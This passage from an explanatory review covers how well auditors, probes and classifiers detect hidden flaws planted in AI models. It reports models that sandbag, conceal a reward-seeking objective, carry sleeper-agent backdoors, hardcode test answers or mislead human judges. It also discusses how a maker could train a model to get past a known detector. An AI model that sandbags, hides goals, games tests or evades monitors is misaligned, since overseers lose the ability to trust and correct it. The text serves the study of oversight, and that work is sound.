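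These guarantees concern the average error on the evaluator's distribution, so a policy can meet them and still fail on a rare trigger. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, instead has the policy prove each answer separately to a fixed verification program. The program rejects any wrong answer with high probability, whatever the policy or input.

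In their experiments, a small transformer learns to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to prove its answer. For 1,071 and 462, it might answer 21 and give the equation 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 as proof. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide the right-hand side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger.

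Training only has to make the policy good enough to prove most of its answers. The evaluator can block unproved answers or pass them to a human. The evaluator doesn't need to know the hypothesis class or the use distribution, and the check works even if the policy recognises tests, contains a backdoor or has changed since the last update. A fraudster who finds a trigger can stop the policy from giving a valid proof, but can't get a wrong answer accepted.

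A proof that an answer is correct requires someone to define formally what counts as correct. That is easy for a greatest common divisor or an invoice total. The company could also require a purchase order with the supplier's digital signature for every payment, and a program can check the signature. But "this supplier is genuine" has no formal definition, and a valid signature is only a substitute for one. If a fraudster steals a supplier's signing key, the assistant can attach a valid proof to a fraudulent payment.

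## How well do detectors find hidden misbehaviour in experiments?

A program can check a greatest common divisor, but for most harmful behaviour evaluators have to rely on detectors that haven't been proven to work. These detectors can be people or AI agents who question a policy, or classifiers applied to its internal activations. To measure how well detectors work, researchers train a known flaw into a model and ask someone who doesn't know the flaw to find it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the laboratory animals that biologists study.

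A detector's *hit rate* is the share of flawed models or inputs that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Both matter, but many experiments measure only the hit rate.

### Human teams against a hidden flaw

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to seek high scores from the reward model, the program that rates answers during training, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams to investigate. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique that worked was inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into more readable parts (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026, *The Model Organism Lottery*).

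Three of the four teams succeeded, so the estimated hit rate is 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval is 19% to 99%. The game also included no harmless models built to look suspicious, so it did not measure a false-alarm rate.

The same year, AISI ran a harder game about *sandbagging*, which means hiding a capability by doing badly on purpose (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team submitted five models, two of which sandbagged. The red team had given two of the three harmless models odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to arouse suspicion.

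A blue team of three or four people had the weights and one weaker model they knew to be harmless. They first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, they could also train the models.

| Model | What it really did | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
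| Oak | Sandbagged on one kind of task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a padded copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

In phase 1 the team caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three harmless models. It even named Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. In phase 2 it caught Cedar but let Oak go, and still accused two harmless models. Someone who called every model harmless would have got three out of five right, which beats both results. (The rules required at least 90% confidence to win, so the team probably exaggerated its confidence.)

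In an earlier trial game, the red team made only a token effort to hide anything. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no harmless model. The decoys therefore probably contributed a lot to the false alarms in the final game.

This game allows a direct comparison of black-box and white-box methods. Reading transcripts revealed nothing about Cedar, because it imitated the real mistakes of a weaker model. Changing the prompt improved some harmless models more than it improved Cedar. Deception probes gave Cedar consistently high scores, which made them the best method of phase 1, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on them. The team had some reason for doubt, since double negatives also triggered the probes, and the probes for Oak did not work at all.

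Training worked even better. After the blue team trained Cedar on a single correct solution to a task, Cedar's performance on that task jumped. The same training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the task where it sandbagged, but the team ran out of time. Some harmless models improved too, one by 10 points on a difficult science test. So restoring hidden performance was easier than telling which models had been hiding it, much as mitigation can be easier than detection in theory. However, this kind of training requires tasks with known solutions, and training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on the one where it sandbagged.

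The two games used ten models and a single blue team, so Taylor and colleagues say they cannot offer any statistical guarantee. One sandbagger, Cedar, went undetected despite a long search of its transcripts. For the worst case, that matters more than any percentage, because a single miss shows that such searches don't catch every sandbagger.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a similar game, in which auditors judged records of complete AI safety research projects, some of which a red-team researcher had sabotaged. Each auditor saw one record at a time without knowing whether it had been sabotaged, and the auditors struggled to catch the sabotage.

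### AI agents as auditors

Human audits are slow, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and secret loyalty to a foreign government, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or example conversations that showed it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's final ten guesses named the planted behaviour.

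With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. In each, a second AI model wrote many varied inputs, for example raw text for the audited model to continue. When the agent had to write such inputs itself, it did no better than with chat, partly because it often didn't write any. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, it never used the tool.

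White-box tools helped only with the easiest models. The table shows the average effect of five such tools, compared with chat alone.

| How the flaw was planted | Training against confession | Change in success rate with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | About zero |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

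In the last group, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points. One white-box tool, which pushes a model's activations towards honesty, reduced success across all models to 22.3%. Models steered this way often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. In other cases, a tool produced good evidence that the agent didn't use. For example, when a model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

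All 56 models had a planted flaw, so AuditBench can't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model without one. The agent was also allowed ten guesses per audit, which is generous. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and be right 71% of the time without looking at the model. The agent didn't know the list, so its score reflects real detection, but in practice an evaluator would have to investigate all ten guesses, most of them wrong.

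The average success rate is also a poor guide to any particular flaw. The most effective tool varies by flaw, so an evaluator who doesn't know the flaw doesn't know which tool to pick. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone revealed the flaw in 1 of 16 audits and the best tools revealed it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped reveal this, but a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation did so in 14 of 16 audits.

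Later work suggests that some of the low scores came from poor tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a better version of the honesty tool on models that had learned their flaw from documents. It reports success rates of about 83% to 91%, compared with 42% to 44% without the tool and 35% to 39% with the original version. But these models were already the easier ones to audit.

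Some planted flaws may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 AuditBench models showed their stated behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed. A new detection method based on fine-tuning then worked on all seven, but even if they were a random sample of flawed models, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that the method works on more than 65% of such models.

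*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes the largest audit of this kind so far, which covers 163 models. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions depending on a patient's sex, age or race. Three white-box tools helped an AI auditor identify the racial bias, but one of them made it worse at identifying the age bias. Auditing without these tools worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias. The auditor also began with ten answers that showed the bias, an advantage that an evaluator looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

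### Detectors that judge one input at a time

Other detectors try to flag an unsafe input or output as it appears. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research aimed for extremely high reliability on a simple task. They trained a classifier to block any story continuation in which someone gets hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers added these examples to its training data.

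On 100,033 random story snippets, 2,447 of them with injuries, the final classifier missed two injuries and blocked about 25% of the harmless snippets. The version without adversarial training also missed two, so random tests on this scale couldn't show whether the extra training had helped. Two misses are also compatible with a true miss rate of 0.26%. The contractors' search did show a difference. Using a tool that suggested wording changes, they took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure before the adversarial training and 26 minutes after it.

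Needing 26 minutes would do little to stop a determined attacker. After publication, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes to write a blatantly gruesome example that the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. Redwood concluded that the project had fallen well short of its aim, and suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. Anthropic later found a more worrying version of the same problem: adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger better without removing the backdoor.

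In 2024, Anthropic tried to detect planted "sleeper agents" from their activations. These models write secure code when the prompt gives one year and insecure code when it gives another. The researchers paired a question about whether the model was a helpful AI with the answers "yes" and "no", recorded the activations after each answer, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then measured how far the activations on a new prompt lay along this direction before the model wrote anything.

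This probe reached an area under the ROC curve of 99.3%. It needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it correctly found nothing in a version of the model without a backdoor. But an area of 99% guarantees little in the worst case, because a detector can reach it while ranking 1% of triggering prompts below every harmless prompt, and an attacker would use those prompts.

Anthropic was surprised at how easy this was. The best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%. On coding questions, one of the most prominent differences between the model's activations was whether the prompt would trigger the backdoor. The researchers warned that this might be a side effect of how they had planted the backdoor.

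*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) supports that warning. The study trained a model to write programs that passed two simple tests, as a stand-in for human approval. Although nobody trained the model to mislead, human judges' error rate in evaluating its programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. A strengthened version of Anthropic's probe still worked on a sleeper agent but was not much better than chance at recognising this model's incorrect programs. The comparison is imperfect because the model may not have represented its programs as wrong, in which case there was no deception to find, but that makes little difference to an evaluator deciding whether to run a program.

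Results on other planted backdoors have been better. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found that several quite different backdoors changed the same small set of features inside a model. A classifier they trained on one backdoor also detected others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner for backdoors with a fixed output. It caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Few experiments report both numbers, but with only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

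Probes for deception in general have performed poorly on inputs unlike their training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) points out that they often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail to transfer from one type of lie to another. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more success, including on sabotage, with probes trained on a much wider range of falsehoods. It also notes that direct comparisons between probes and black-box monitors have given mixed results.

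### Are planted flaws easier or harder to find than natural ones?

Planted flaws may be easier to detect partly because researchers usually add them in a short burst of training on a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models trained this way with the originals. The differences in activations revealed the subject of the extra training, even when the models were reading unrelated text. These traces were strong enough to obscure the effects of ordinary chat training. A flaw that emerged gradually from varied training data would probably leave much weaker traces.

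Szablewski and colleagues tested white-box tools on 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily the tools could find a quirk still depended heavily on how the model had acquired it. Quirks blended into the model's normal training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, were often harder to find than quirks added in the usual short burst of training.

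More realistic models are sometimes easier to read, though. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models and found that one white-box tool worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's abilities. Among their own medical models, the racial bias was easier to see in those that had kept more medical knowledge, but the sex bias was harder to see in those that had kept more of their ability to chat.

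Planted flaws could instead be harder to find than natural ones, because someone has worked to hide them. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, and AISI's red team chose its models and tasks to defeat the blue team. The red team also trained its sandbagging models directly to do badly in certain situations, so they didn't need to reason about when to do it. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might have to work this out in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. But such a model might also adapt to the evaluator's methods, which their models couldn't do.

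I put more weight on the first view for white-box tools and am unsure about black-box ones. Narrow training leaves traces in the activations, which helps tools that read them, while training against confession mainly hinders an auditor who asks questions. Only one experiment here used the same kind of probe on both a planted and an unplanned flaw, and the probe worked far better on the planted one. That single comparison is consistent with the evidence about traces. Planting can also help black-box tools. In AuditBench, text completion worked especially well on models that had learned their flaw from documents describing it, and a natural flaw may not come from such documents.

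### When the maker knows the detector

Suppose a detector catches all of 100 planted models drawn at random from some source. Then, at 95% confidence, it misses at most about 3% of flawed models from that source. The calculation is the same as for clean random tests, except that the random draws are models instead of inputs. The bound doesn't apply when a maker who knows the detector chooses the model, because the maker only has to find one flawed policy that the detector misses.

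This search may not require much skill. A maker who trains 100 flawed versions will probably get at least one past a detector that misses 3% of them, just as a developer can test many candidates and release one that passes. Validating the detector on 10,000 planted models would lower the upper limit on its miss rate to 0.03%, but a maker who trains 10,000 versions, or trains one directly against the detector, could still get past it.

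The experiments mostly don't test models trained to evade a known detector. AISI did not let the red team train its models against white-box detectors, because earlier work had shown that such training can defeat them. Even without it, the red team could cause false alarms with double negatives, which it had already seen trigger deception probes in other models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* raises the same concern about Anthropic's probes, since a backdoor trained against a known probe may not produce the same activations.

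To rule out such a policy, an evaluator needs a proof that the detector catches every unsafe policy in some class, and a reason to believe that the maker's policy belongs to that class. Tests on planted models can't provide either, however many models are tested. The cryptographic backdoors show that for some classes, no efficient detector can catch every unsafe policy.

The evaluator can also try to choose last, by keeping several detectors secret and picking one at random after the maker hands over the policy. As in the game with inputs A, B and C, this can give the evaluator a reasonable chance of detecting misbehaviour it would otherwise certainly miss. It works only while the maker cannot prepare for all the detectors at once, and a maker who learns why the evaluator rejected one version can adapt the next.
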